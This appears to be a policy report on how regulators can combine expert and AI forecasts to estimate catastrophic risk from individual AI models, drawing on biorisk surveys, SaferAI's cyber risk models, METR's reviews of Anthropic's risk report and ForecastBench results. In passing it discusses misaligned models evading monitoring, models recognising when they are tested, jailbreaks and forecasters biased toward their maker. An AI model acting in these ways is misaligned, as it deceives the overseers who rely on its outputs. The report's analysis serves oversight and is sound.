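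The case against combining the forecasts is that the result may describe a view that almost nobody holds. Only two of the 22 participants in 2023 ended with a forecast between 5% and 15%, although the mean was 11.9%. A reader who saw only the mean would think the panel roughly agreed that the risk was moderate. She would also miss the reasons for the disagreement, which can help a regulator decide what to monitor. Most of the dispute was about what happens after AI overtakes people at most kinds of work. The concerned group cared most about alignment, while the sceptics were waiting for evidence of real harm.

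Separate figures can also show agreement that an average hides. Several sceptics thought their own estimates were alarmingly high. One considered even a 1% risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. A regulator can ask both camps directly whether they would support a particular safety rule.

The better default is therefore to publish every forecast with its written reasons, grouped by type of panellist. If the law requires one number, the regulator can add it, using a formula she chose before seeing the forecasts, and show what the other formulas would have given. With a limit of 5%, for example, the mean of the 2023 forecasts would be above the limit, but the median and the geometric mean of odds would be below it. In that case the panel has not settled whether the risk is acceptable, and the regulator should say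 so and give her own reasons for the decision.

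## From forecasts about the world to an estimate for one model

Most panels forecast the risk to the world from all AI systems, but a regulator usually has to decide about one system. If a panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, she still does not know how much keeping a particular model off the market would lower that chance. She needs the model's marginal risk, which is the chance of harm if the developer releases it minus the chance if the developer does not, with everything else unchanged.

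Panellists who cannot test the model can help estimate its risk in two ways. They can forecast how the risk would change if an AI system reached a certain test result, and the regulator can then check whether the new model has reached it. Or they can estimate the inputs to a risk model, which is a calculation that covers each step of an attack, up to the damage it does.

### Forecasts that depend on a test result

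The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports the largest survey of experts on how AI might help people make biological weapons. The researchers surveyed 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom reported knowledge of both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and then how that chance would change in 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

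The median expert forecast was initially 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that, in early 2026, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to troubleshoot experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers, so the wide gap between the two groups in the 2022 tournament did not reappear.

In another scenario, AI let half of all non-experts make live influenza virus, and the median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% with two safeguards. The first required developers to keep the inner workings of leading models private and to protect those models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safety filters. Under the second, major economies required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

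Every epidemic in the question kills more than 100,000 people, so multiplying the added risk by 100,000 gives a minimum for the expected deaths.

| Assumption | Annual risk | Added risk, in points | Added deaths a year, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | | |
| AI matches the top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 1.2 | 1,200 |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% | 0.95 | 950 |
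| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 0.1 | 100 |

The true figures could be far higher. If one in ten of these epidemics killed 10 million people, those alone would add 12,000 expected deaths a year in the 1.5% scenario. A regulator weighing expected deaths against a model's benefits should therefore consider how large an epidemic would be as well as how likely it is.

The safeguards removed about 90% of the added risk, but a developer cannot attribute that reduction to its own filters, because the estimate also assumes a law on DNA orders and a rule that binds every other developer.

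Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after they answered. If the regulator takes the forecast literally, the risk for 2028 is now 1.5%.

But a forecaster who heard of the result could reasonably decide that the test was easier than she had thought. Someone who expected a pass in the 2030s probably imagined an AI system with many other abilities that o3 lacked. The people who forecast the laboratory trial answered after o3's success, and their median for a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, which does not suggest a fivefold increase. The comparison is rough because the two panels had different members. But they gave similar estimates of the risk if AI let half of beginners succeed, at 1.25% and 1.3%. A trial of what people manage to do with AI may therefore be a better condition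 for a forecast than a test score.

### Conditioning is not causation

A test result is also news about the world, and this affects how much a regulator can learn from the forecast. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that biotechnology is advancing quickly, in which case the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.9%. Otherwise it is 0.15%, which makes 0.3% overall. She thinks an AI system is 60% likely to pass the test if biotechnology is advancing quickly, since the same data and tools help both, and 5% likely if it is not. When she hears that a system has passed, her probability of fast progress rises from 20% to

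(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%

and her estimate of the epidemic risk rises to

0.75 × 0.9% + 0.25 × 0.15% ≈ 0.71%

In this example, the estimate more than doubles even though the AI system does nothing to cause epidemics and banning it would save nobody. The real increase from 0.3% to 1.5% probably reflects both the help AI would give attackers and what else would be true in a world where AI had advanced so quickly.

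The regulator can separate them by asking about her own decision. She could ask panellists to imagine that a lottery will decide whether the developer may release this model next month or must wait a year, and to estimate the chance of an epidemic in each case. The lottery result is unrelated to the state of biotechnology, so any difference between the two estimates has to come from the release.

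Rival models also make it harder to estimate the risk from one model. Suppose five developers sell equally capable models, and any one of them is enough to raise the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would make no difference, although the five together add 1.2 percentage points.

One way to divide the responsibility is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each model adds over every order in which the models could have arrived. Whichever model comes first adds 1.2 points and the rest add nothing, so each model's share is 0.24 points. These shares could be useful for setting fees or liability, but they do not predict the effect of the regulator blocking one model, which is zero in this example.

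A regulator who considers only how much risk each new model adds over existing models can also end up approving a large total increase in risk. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6. She should ask for two comparisons, one with the models already available and one with a fixed date in the past.

### SaferAI's risk models

Conditional forecasts don't show the steps a panellist imagines between a test score and a disaster. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, tries to write these steps down. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks. Anyone can enter an AI system's test scores into a finished risk model and get an estimate of the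 yearly damage that attackers would do with such a system.

The researchers began by choosing scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a method. Attackers ranged from hobbyists to the most capable states. The researchers dropped combinations that were unrealistic, such as hobbyists sabotaging a power station, and those where they expected AI to make little difference. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, they settled on nine scenarios, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small companies, and espionage by states.

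For each scenario, they split the risk into four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs to 120, the attempts per gang to 25, the success rate to 8% and the cost per success to $600,000, the expected damage is $144 million. No factor rose by more than 60%, but the total nearly tripled. The higher success rate accounts for about 44% of the increase, if each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth ratio divided by the logarithm of the total growth ratio. Murray and colleagues use this version of the Shapley value to find out where AI helps attackers most.

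The researchers broke down the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. It lists 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving around inside it and stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the scenario succeeds, so they multiplied together the chances of each tactic succeeding, given that the one before it had succeeded.

They then estimated a baseline value for each factor, assuming attackers get no real help from AI. The figures came from government agencies, police forces, security companies and the press, and most dated from the previous two or three years. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each risk model.

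To connect the baseline to AI, the researchers needed measurable signs of what a model can do. They looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. They ranked these by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

Experts supplied the estimates linking benchmark performance to damage. The researchers used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a form of the Delphi method. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited agreed to take part. Each expert considered an AI system that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty, and estimated, for example, the chance that a ransomware gang using it would get into a small company's network.

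For every such question, each expert gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, then said how confident she was that the true value lay within the range. Experts seem to be less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when they must give a range for a fixed one. The nine experts wrote down their reasons, discussed one another's answers in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and then answered every question again in private. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had up to 50 ranges to fill in.

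A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers. In each of many random draws, it picked one expert, took a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. The results form a distribution of yearly damage, so a regulator can see both the average and how uncertain the experts were about the total.

### What the exercise cost and found

The human panel covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. Its work took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. At that rate, all nine scenarios would have cost about $90,000, which is little for a government, but it would be harder to find experts willing to give up so many weeks. The researchers used a language model in place of experts for the other eight scenarios.

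Estimated damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower for espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to a belief that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in the language model's answers, whose ranges were narrower than those in the baseline. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

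Some of the human answers were odd too. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. The nine experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers and the damage per attack than about the chance of success. They disagreed most when the AI system was more capable than any they had seen, which is the case a regulator wants to know about when assessing a new frontier model.

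### Using the result for one AI system

SaferAI's baseline is a world without AI, so the regulator has to look up two damage estimates, one for the new model's scores and one for the scores of the best model attackers already have. In the example above, attackers with no AI do $50 million of damage and attackers with the new model do $144 million. If existing models already bring the damage to $130 million, the new one adds $14 million, not $94 million.

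The researchers also assume that attackers can use everything the AI system is able to do. Two models with equal scores therefore get the same estimate, even if one has strong safeguards and the other has none. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets round the safeguards. If 30% of the gangs in the example could do so and the rest went on as before, the damage would be about

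0.3 × $144 million + 0.7 × $50 million ≈ $78 million

A panel could estimate that 30%, but only if someone had attacked the safeguards and shared the results.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts about such methods. SaferAI staff helped write the paper, which makes its criticisms more convincing. The participants thought that many current estimates are lower bounds, because any list of scenarios leaves some out. If so, a regulator could block a model when the estimate exceeded her limit, but could not call it safe when the estimate fell below that limit.

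SaferAI's risk models don't give a reliable bound, because they contain two opposing errors and nobody knows which is larger. They leave out whole types of attack, which makes the total too low, but they also assume weak safeguards and defenders who never adapt, which makes the estimated damage within each scenario too high.

Jackson and colleagues also object that most risk models treat their inputs as independent. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. SaferAI deals with part of this by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time, so an expert who is pessimistic throughout stays pessimistic throughout. It does not allow for an expert whose own errors go together. Suppose she is unsure whether AI is much use to attackers. If it is, each of five steps has an 80% chance of success, and if not, 20%. Taking the average of 50% for every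 step gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But the steps succeed or fail for the same reason, so the right answer is

(0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) / 2 ≈ 16%

which is five times as high. Estimating these connections would mean many more questions, since five inputs have 10 pairs and ten have 45. The workshop paper takes this as an argument for small risk models.

The benchmarks are another weak point. Workshop participants thought that test scores show whether an ability exists, but not how often people would use it or how much harm would follow. They also worried about AI systems recognising when they are being tested, and about tests that every new model passes. Once two models solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench, SaferAI's method cannot distinguish between them. The method also has no benchmark for deceiving people, though amateur phishing is one of its nine scenarios.

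Nobody has checked the estimates against real losses. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and reports of cyberattacks rarely mention whether the attacker used AI. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking the estimates one part at a time. For example, an experiment could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers with a single step, and a regulator could compare the result with the panel's prediction for that step.

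The paper doesn't settle who should make the estimates. Few people know both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI systems work, and participants doubted whether superforecasters could judge unfamiliar technical details. The easiest way to find out would be to ask experts and superforecasters the same questions before one of these experiments.

### Would it be better to ask directly?

In an online discussion with SaferAI's researchers, a critic proposed a simpler method, which was to give the experts everything known about the new model and ask how much damage it will do in a year. He thought benchmark scores were weak evidence of the likely impact of a model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and that experts with a full description could estimate that impact better than a formula.

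The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about and easier to agree on. When asked for a total, each expert may imagine a different attack, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the risk or about the question. A risk model also shows which step contributes most to the risk, which helps in choosing safeguards. The researchers cited older studies in which people estimated the parts of a problem better than the whole, but conceded that combining the parts might erase the gain.

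The critic was not persuaded that agreement on narrow questions is a good sign. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers have settled that dispute for them by choosing the formula. He also listed things the formula leaves out: more criminals try an attack when it becomes profitable, companies spend more on defence and governments step in when losses mount, and defenders can use the same AI to find flaws in their own software. Any of these could change the total more than a better estimate of one step would.

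The critic has the stronger case on the size of the risk. SaferAI's researchers agreed that treating attack and defence as fixed was probably their method's greatest weakness, and an expert who estimates the risk directly can at least try to account for how people react. But a regulator may have to defend her decision in court or before a parliament, and a direct estimate gives her little supporting reasoning to present. If she uses a risk model, a developer who disputes the result has to say which number is wrong.

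Nuclear regulation offers some support for writing the steps down. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large attempt to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster from the failures that could lead to it. Critics attacked its numbers, and the US regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that minor faults contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident later that year began with minor faults. The comparison is limited because criminals change their behaviour in response to safeguards, unlike reactor parts.

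SaferAI would like to try both methods on the same experts but has lacked the time and money. A regulator could do this on a small scale by asking panellists for a direct estimate of the total as well as estimates for the steps, as she would for extinction. If the direct estimate differs from the total calculated from the steps, she could ask the panellists what the formula leaves out.

### What lack of access costs

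Whichever method it uses, the panel depends on what the developer discloses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the fullest accounts a developer has given of its own models. In one section, Anthropic argues that there is little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The public version leaves out some material.

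In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

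A panel that read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and even a small change in trust can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose panellists believe that monitoring catches 95% of dangerous actions, and the withheld examples lower their estimate to 85%. The share they expect to get through triples from 5% to 15%, and so does their estimate of any risk that monitoring is supposed to contain.

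The reviewers still reached the same overall conclusion as Anthropic, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good goals. The reason matters to a regulator as much as the conclusion, because good monitoring might also keep the next model safe, while a finding based on limited capability no longer applies once a more capable model arrives.

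Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report for this review and did not test any models. They describe their work as relatively lightweight. A panel could have done the same reading in a few days, so access to documents may be very useful even when a panel cannot have access to the model.

METR had deeper access for another section of the same report, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic gave it the private version and extensive other unpublished data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A regulator whose safeguards depend on that threshold would want to know this even if it didn't change her estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

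Two reviews of one company by one evaluator are limited evidence. METR also did not record what it would have concluded from the public version alone, so the value of access is still a matter of judgement.

The terms of access can also affect what the public learns. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or remove any part of its text. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. But if a developer does veto a review, outsiders may never hear of it, so published reviews could look more favourable than the full set. Under the better November terms, Anthropic could remove unpublished information, but METR could disclose any removal and say whether the missing material mattered to the findings.

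### What to give a panel that cannot have the model

A regulator who cannot get access to the model for her panel can still ask the developer for a good deal. In rough order of how easy they are to obtain, she could seek:

- The public risk report, turned into questions. Anthropic's argues that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If those phrases mean 5% and 60%, there is a 2% chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to contain it. If they mean 1% and 70%, the chance is 0.3%. Panellists should give their own number for each claim.

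- Full conditions for each test, including the number of attempts, the tools the model had, the money spent, and whether the safety filters were on. Jackson and colleagues would like developers to use a standard form for this, so that outsiders can compare one model with another.

- The internal risk report, which panellists could read in a secure room. If the developer refuses, one trusted reader could compare the two versions and tell the panel whether the missing parts would raise or lower a careful person's estimate. METR did something similar in its study of four developers, where it stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, no further withheld information was important to its conclusions.

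- Records of failures, such as attempts at misuse, successful jailbreaks, and the share of planted dangerous actions that the monitoring missed. Workshop participants warned that developers tend to report successes, so the regulator should ask for all cases in a set period instead of a selection.

- Answers to the panel's own questions. An outside evaluator with access could run a few experiments that the panellists choose and send back the results. The panel would then decide what to look for without handling the model.

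Because some of this material could help an attacker, the workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, with general findings for the public and detailed attack scenarios only for trusted bodies. They also suggested legal protection for developers who report a danger in good faith before fixing it, since otherwise the safest course for a company is to write nothing down.

The documents a panel reads can change while it is at work. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it issued a review and then an updated version that anticipated revisions to the report. The regulator should record which version her panellists read and date their estimate.

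She can also measure how much access to confidential material changes the panel's estimates. Everyone on the panel would first make an estimate from public sources. Two-thirds would then read the confidential material and estimate again, while the others would reconsider their first answers without it, to show how much estimates change from reconsideration alone. If the readers' estimates rise much more than the others', the regulator has evidence that the public account makes the model look safer than it is, and a reason to demand the same material for the next model.

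## Adding AI forecasters to the panel

A human panel takes a few months to answer a few dozen questions. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts and took several years. An AI model studied by a panel may already have a successor by the time the panel reports.

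An AI forecaster is usually a frontier language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through lengthy research before it gives a probability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds these systems, says one can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. A regulator could ask an AI forecaster the same question under many assumptions and ask again whenever the evidence changed. She could also score it on thousands of resolved questions, far more than any human panellist would answer.

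Forecasting under many combinations of assumptions is the most attractive use of AI forecasters and the least proven. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, too many to ask a person to work through. But according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with real events.

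### ForecastBench

The main public comparison of AI forecasters with superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions about events that have not happened yet, so no system can have read the answers. Half are "market questions", which the institute takes from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The score is

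100 × (1 − √B)

where B is the Brier score, adjusted for how hard the questions were. Someone who always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and so gets 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model had a score of 0.101. It projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median forecast for when AI would beat the benchmark was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

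By July, AI had roughly caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top AI system, from Cassi AI, is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as are systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. These values are too high to show a real difference, but they don't prove that there is none.

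A week later, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, published a reply titled *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly revised their answers. They normally work in teams and update often. The reply also objects that many questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are unlike those decision-makers ask.

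The complaint about the old baseline is fair, since the institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment was less justified in saying that Metaculus's professionals had beaten AI in every contest by a large margin, because by then the margin had almost disappeared.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus tests people and AI systems, or bots, on the same live questions, which avoids relying on an old baseline. It hides the professional forecasters' answers so that bots cannot copy them. In spring 2026, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered 99 of the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Metaculus combined each group's answers into a team forecast and compared the two. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season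 so far. A negative score means that the professionals won, and zero would mean a tie.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, so the best individual human forecasters still have a small edge.

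A regulator can reasonably conclude that the best AI systems forecast events a few months ahead about as well as skilled people do. That conclusion does not extend to every chatbot. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

### Simulated experts

Risk models need some estimates that, unlike forecasts in a contest, nobody can check later, such as a ransomware gang's chance of success with a particular AI system. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models can supply these estimates by running a Delphi study in which every participant was a language model. Five copies of the same model played different experts, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and a language model acting as mediator summarised their answers between rounds.

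The researchers first tested the simulated experts on figures they could check. They listed various AI systems' scores on a cybersecurity benchmark, left one out, and asked for the missing score. Across three benchmarks, estimated and true scores had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, most of this accuracy disappeared, so the estimates relied on the models' prior information about the systems.

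This task was easier than estimating risk, because a model can fill in a missing score using information about which AI systems are strong. It also used only one round of answers, so it can't show whether the discussion helped. The comparison with three human studies is more relevant.

| Human study | Simulated experts' answers |
|---|---|
| Chance of creating working malware with AI's help | GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 12.8; two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 |
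| Ten factors in ransomware attacks | Close to the human medians on probabilities; Opus 4.1 expected AI to increase the numbers of attackers and attempts more than people did |
| Sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050, with strong warming | About 65 mm from both models, against 120 mm from people |

The ransomware study is from SaferAI, and Fritz co-wrote it. Murray and colleagues also used simulated experts in that study. The simulated experts' probabilities were again close to the human experts', but their estimates of how much AI would increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were much lower. Their estimates were also less uncertain than the human experts', especially for the most capable AI systems.

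Such low figures are dangerous for a safety regulator because they understate the risk, although researchers call them "conservative". The errors also compound, because a risk model multiplies these quantities. If the simulated experts put all three 30% lower than people would, the estimated total damage would be about two-thirds lower. A regulator can't just scale the answers up, because Opus 4.1's estimates in the later study were too high, if the human medians are right.

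The ransomware question was only about the size of the payment, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the average payment in their briefing ($550,000) by the share of victims who pay (30%) and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the error in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, after which GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human medians. Reconvening a human panel would have cost more. But comparison with the human answers had shown that something was wrong, and a regulator who used only simulated experts might never have noticed.

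### Rare and distant events

AI forecasters' good results on questions about the next few months may not carry over to a catastrophe decades away. The same is true of superforecasters, so this is no reason to prefer people. AI forecasters also seem to share superforecasters' known tendency to underestimate AI progress. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Adding AI forecasters to a panel is therefore unlikely to correct this tendency.

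Testing how well forecasters judge small probabilities takes more questions than people are willing to answer, but a regulator could ask an AI forecaster about 5,000 unrelated events, such as coups and bank failures. If it gives them an average probability of 0.4%, about 20 should happen, and chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 11 or more than 29. If 50 happen, the forecaster's small probabilities are too low.

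The accuracy of AI on long-range forecasts is much harder to test. Asking a model to forecast from the year 2000 and checking its answers against what happened isn't a fair test, because its training data includes the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this kind of leak as a reason to distrust several papers in which AI supposedly matched superforecasters on questions that were already resolved.

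A regulator can use randomised trials to test an AI forecaster on conditional questions. Before the results of a trial like the one with laboratory beginners come out, she can ask the forecaster how each group will do. She can later compare its prediction for each group, and the predicted difference between the groups, with the results.

### Ten copies are not ten opinions

Language models learn from much the same texts, so they may make the same mistakes. Giving them different personas hardly helps. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz gave each model five expert personas. In the first round, two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the discussion, the average gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the gap between models fell only to 4.4.

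The benefit of averaging depends on such differences. If two forecasts are a and b, the squared error of their average is lower than the average of their squared errors by exactly

(a − b)² / 4

whatever the outcome. With differences of 4.4 and 0.5 points, averaging two models therefore gains roughly 77 times as much as averaging two personas. Even so, the gain from two models is only about 0.0005 on the Brier scale, a fortieth of the superforecasters' lead in October 2025.

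Models can also differ from each other and still be wrong in the same direction. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both forecast about half as much sea-level rise by 2050 as the humans did. Nobody knows yet which forecast is right, but a regulator who saw only the two models would have taken their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Human experts read the same papers too, so the useful question is how much worse the problem is for AI. To find out, the regulator can give several models, and some people, a few hundred questions with numerical answers that will soon be known. If two forecasters' errors are unrelated and neither leans high or low, both will be too high or both too low about half the time. If their errors follow a bell curve and they fall on the same side a share s of the time, the correlation between the errors is

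ρ = sin(π(s − ½))

Two-thirds of the time means a correlation of 0.5, and 80% means 0.81. At 0.81, ten models are worth about 1.2 with unrelated errors.

### Repeating published estimates

An AI forecaster's estimate of 3% may come from its own reasoning or from an account of the 2022 tournament. There is good evidence that AI systems rely heavily on other people's numbers. For its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

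Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that a forecaster who simply submitted that price would have scored 70.9 in August 2026. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they did not, hardly better than answering 50% every time. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price. Only Cassi's system (76.6) and the superforecasters (75.6) showed some sign of improving on it, but neither improvement was significant after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

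AI forecasters have no liquid market on AI catastrophe to copy, so a regulator should not expect the accuracy in those scores to carry over. People copy too. The superforecasters saw the same prices and mentioned them in their reasoning, and some experts in the 2022 tournament took their figures from Ord's book. Copying a good estimate is sensible if the aim is accuracy, but it misleads a regulator who counts the copy as a second opinion.

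A researcher can measure how strongly an AI forecaster follows a panel's estimate with an experiment that would be hard to justify on human panellists. She gives the forecaster the same briefing in every run, but with an invented panel estimate of 0.3% in half the runs and 10% in the other half. The invented figures differ by a factor of 33. If the forecaster's answers differ by a factor of 10 between the two halves, they have shifted about two-thirds as much as the invented figures on a log scale (ln 10 / ln 33 ≈ 0.66), so its estimate mostly reflects the figure it was shown.

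This doesn't detect numbers the model remembers from its training. To catch those, she can change the event so that no published figure fits, for instance by asking about the death of 3% of humanity, then 10%, then 30%. If the model gives nearly the same answer each time, it is probably repeating a familiar number, since a forecaster that had reasoned about the question should give clearly different answers.

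### The developer's interest

Two of the companies with leading entries on ForecastBench, xAI and Google DeepMind, make the kind of model that a regulator would want to assess. Forecasting start-ups aren't fully independent of large developers either, because most of their systems run on those developers' models. Even if a developer rigs nothing, a model that has learned to describe its maker's safety work warmly might overrate that work when it estimates risk.

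A model could forecast elections and share prices perfectly and still favour its maker, so the accuracy tests above would not reveal this bias. To check for it, the regulator can produce versions of one safety report that differ only in the developer's name, then ask each company's model to estimate the risk in each version. A model is biased if, over many runs, it gives 2% when the report names its own maker and 3% when it names a rival.

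Swapping names cannot reveal a bias in favour of AI companies in general. A rough check is to ask the AI forecasters about other dangers as well. If they agree with the human panel about pandemics and nuclear war but give far lower probabilities for AI catastrophe, they might still be right, but the regulator should read their reasons closely before using their figures.

She can reduce the developer's control by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two of them, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 at estimating benchmark scores in Lorenz and Fritz's tests. If she runs the model on her own computers, the developer can't see the questions or change the model halfway through. This also protects confidential documents, since a company that shares an internal risk report will not want it sent to a competitor's servers. But AI developers make the open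 models too, so she should run the name test on them as well.

### A place on the panel

Regulators could copy the format of Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which publishes forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and AI side by side, along with the reasoning from three companies' AI systems. Readers can see where the human and AI forecasts differ, which a combined average would not show.

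Human panellists should give their first estimates before they see any from AI, or forty people may end up giving versions of one model's answer. They could read the AI's arguments in the second round, as they would another panellist's.

AI forecasters are most useful where a risk model needs more estimates than people will supply. Nine scenarios the size of SaferAI's ransomware scenario, with 50 estimates each, would need 450 estimates. A regulator could have AI make all of them and ask human experts to make a random 45, about as many as SaferAI's experts completed in eight weeks. If the AI's estimates differ consistently from the experts', for example by being lower for damage, the regulator will know which of the remaining AI estimates to distrust.

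For the probability of catastrophe itself, she should keep the AI figure out of the human median. If the law requires a single number that includes both, she should count all the AI forecasters together as one or two panellists, depending on how closely their errors match, so that nobody can decide the result by running the most copies.

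## Setting panel numbers beside developers' estimates and legal thresholds

Suppose a panel estimates a 0.02% chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe within a year. A regulator could write into law a risk limit that imposes new duties on any developer whose model exceeds it. She could compare the panel's estimate with the developer's own, or use it as a starting value and revise it as test results arrive. She could also publish it as a record of what informed people believe. The estimate needs to be most reliable if it triggers legal duties, and least reliable if it is only published.

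### Four uses for a panel's number

For a panel's estimate to serve as a legal trigger, it would have to be about one model, and a second panel following the same procedure would have to reach an estimate on the same side of the threshold. Current panels are far from meeting these conditions. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the average of the same 22 forecasts ranged from 1.2% to 11.9%, depending on the type of average used.

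The number can be less precise if the duty is cheap. If a disaster would cost L, and a duty costs C and would prevent a share s of the risk, the duty pays for itself when the probability of disaster exceeds

C / (s × L)

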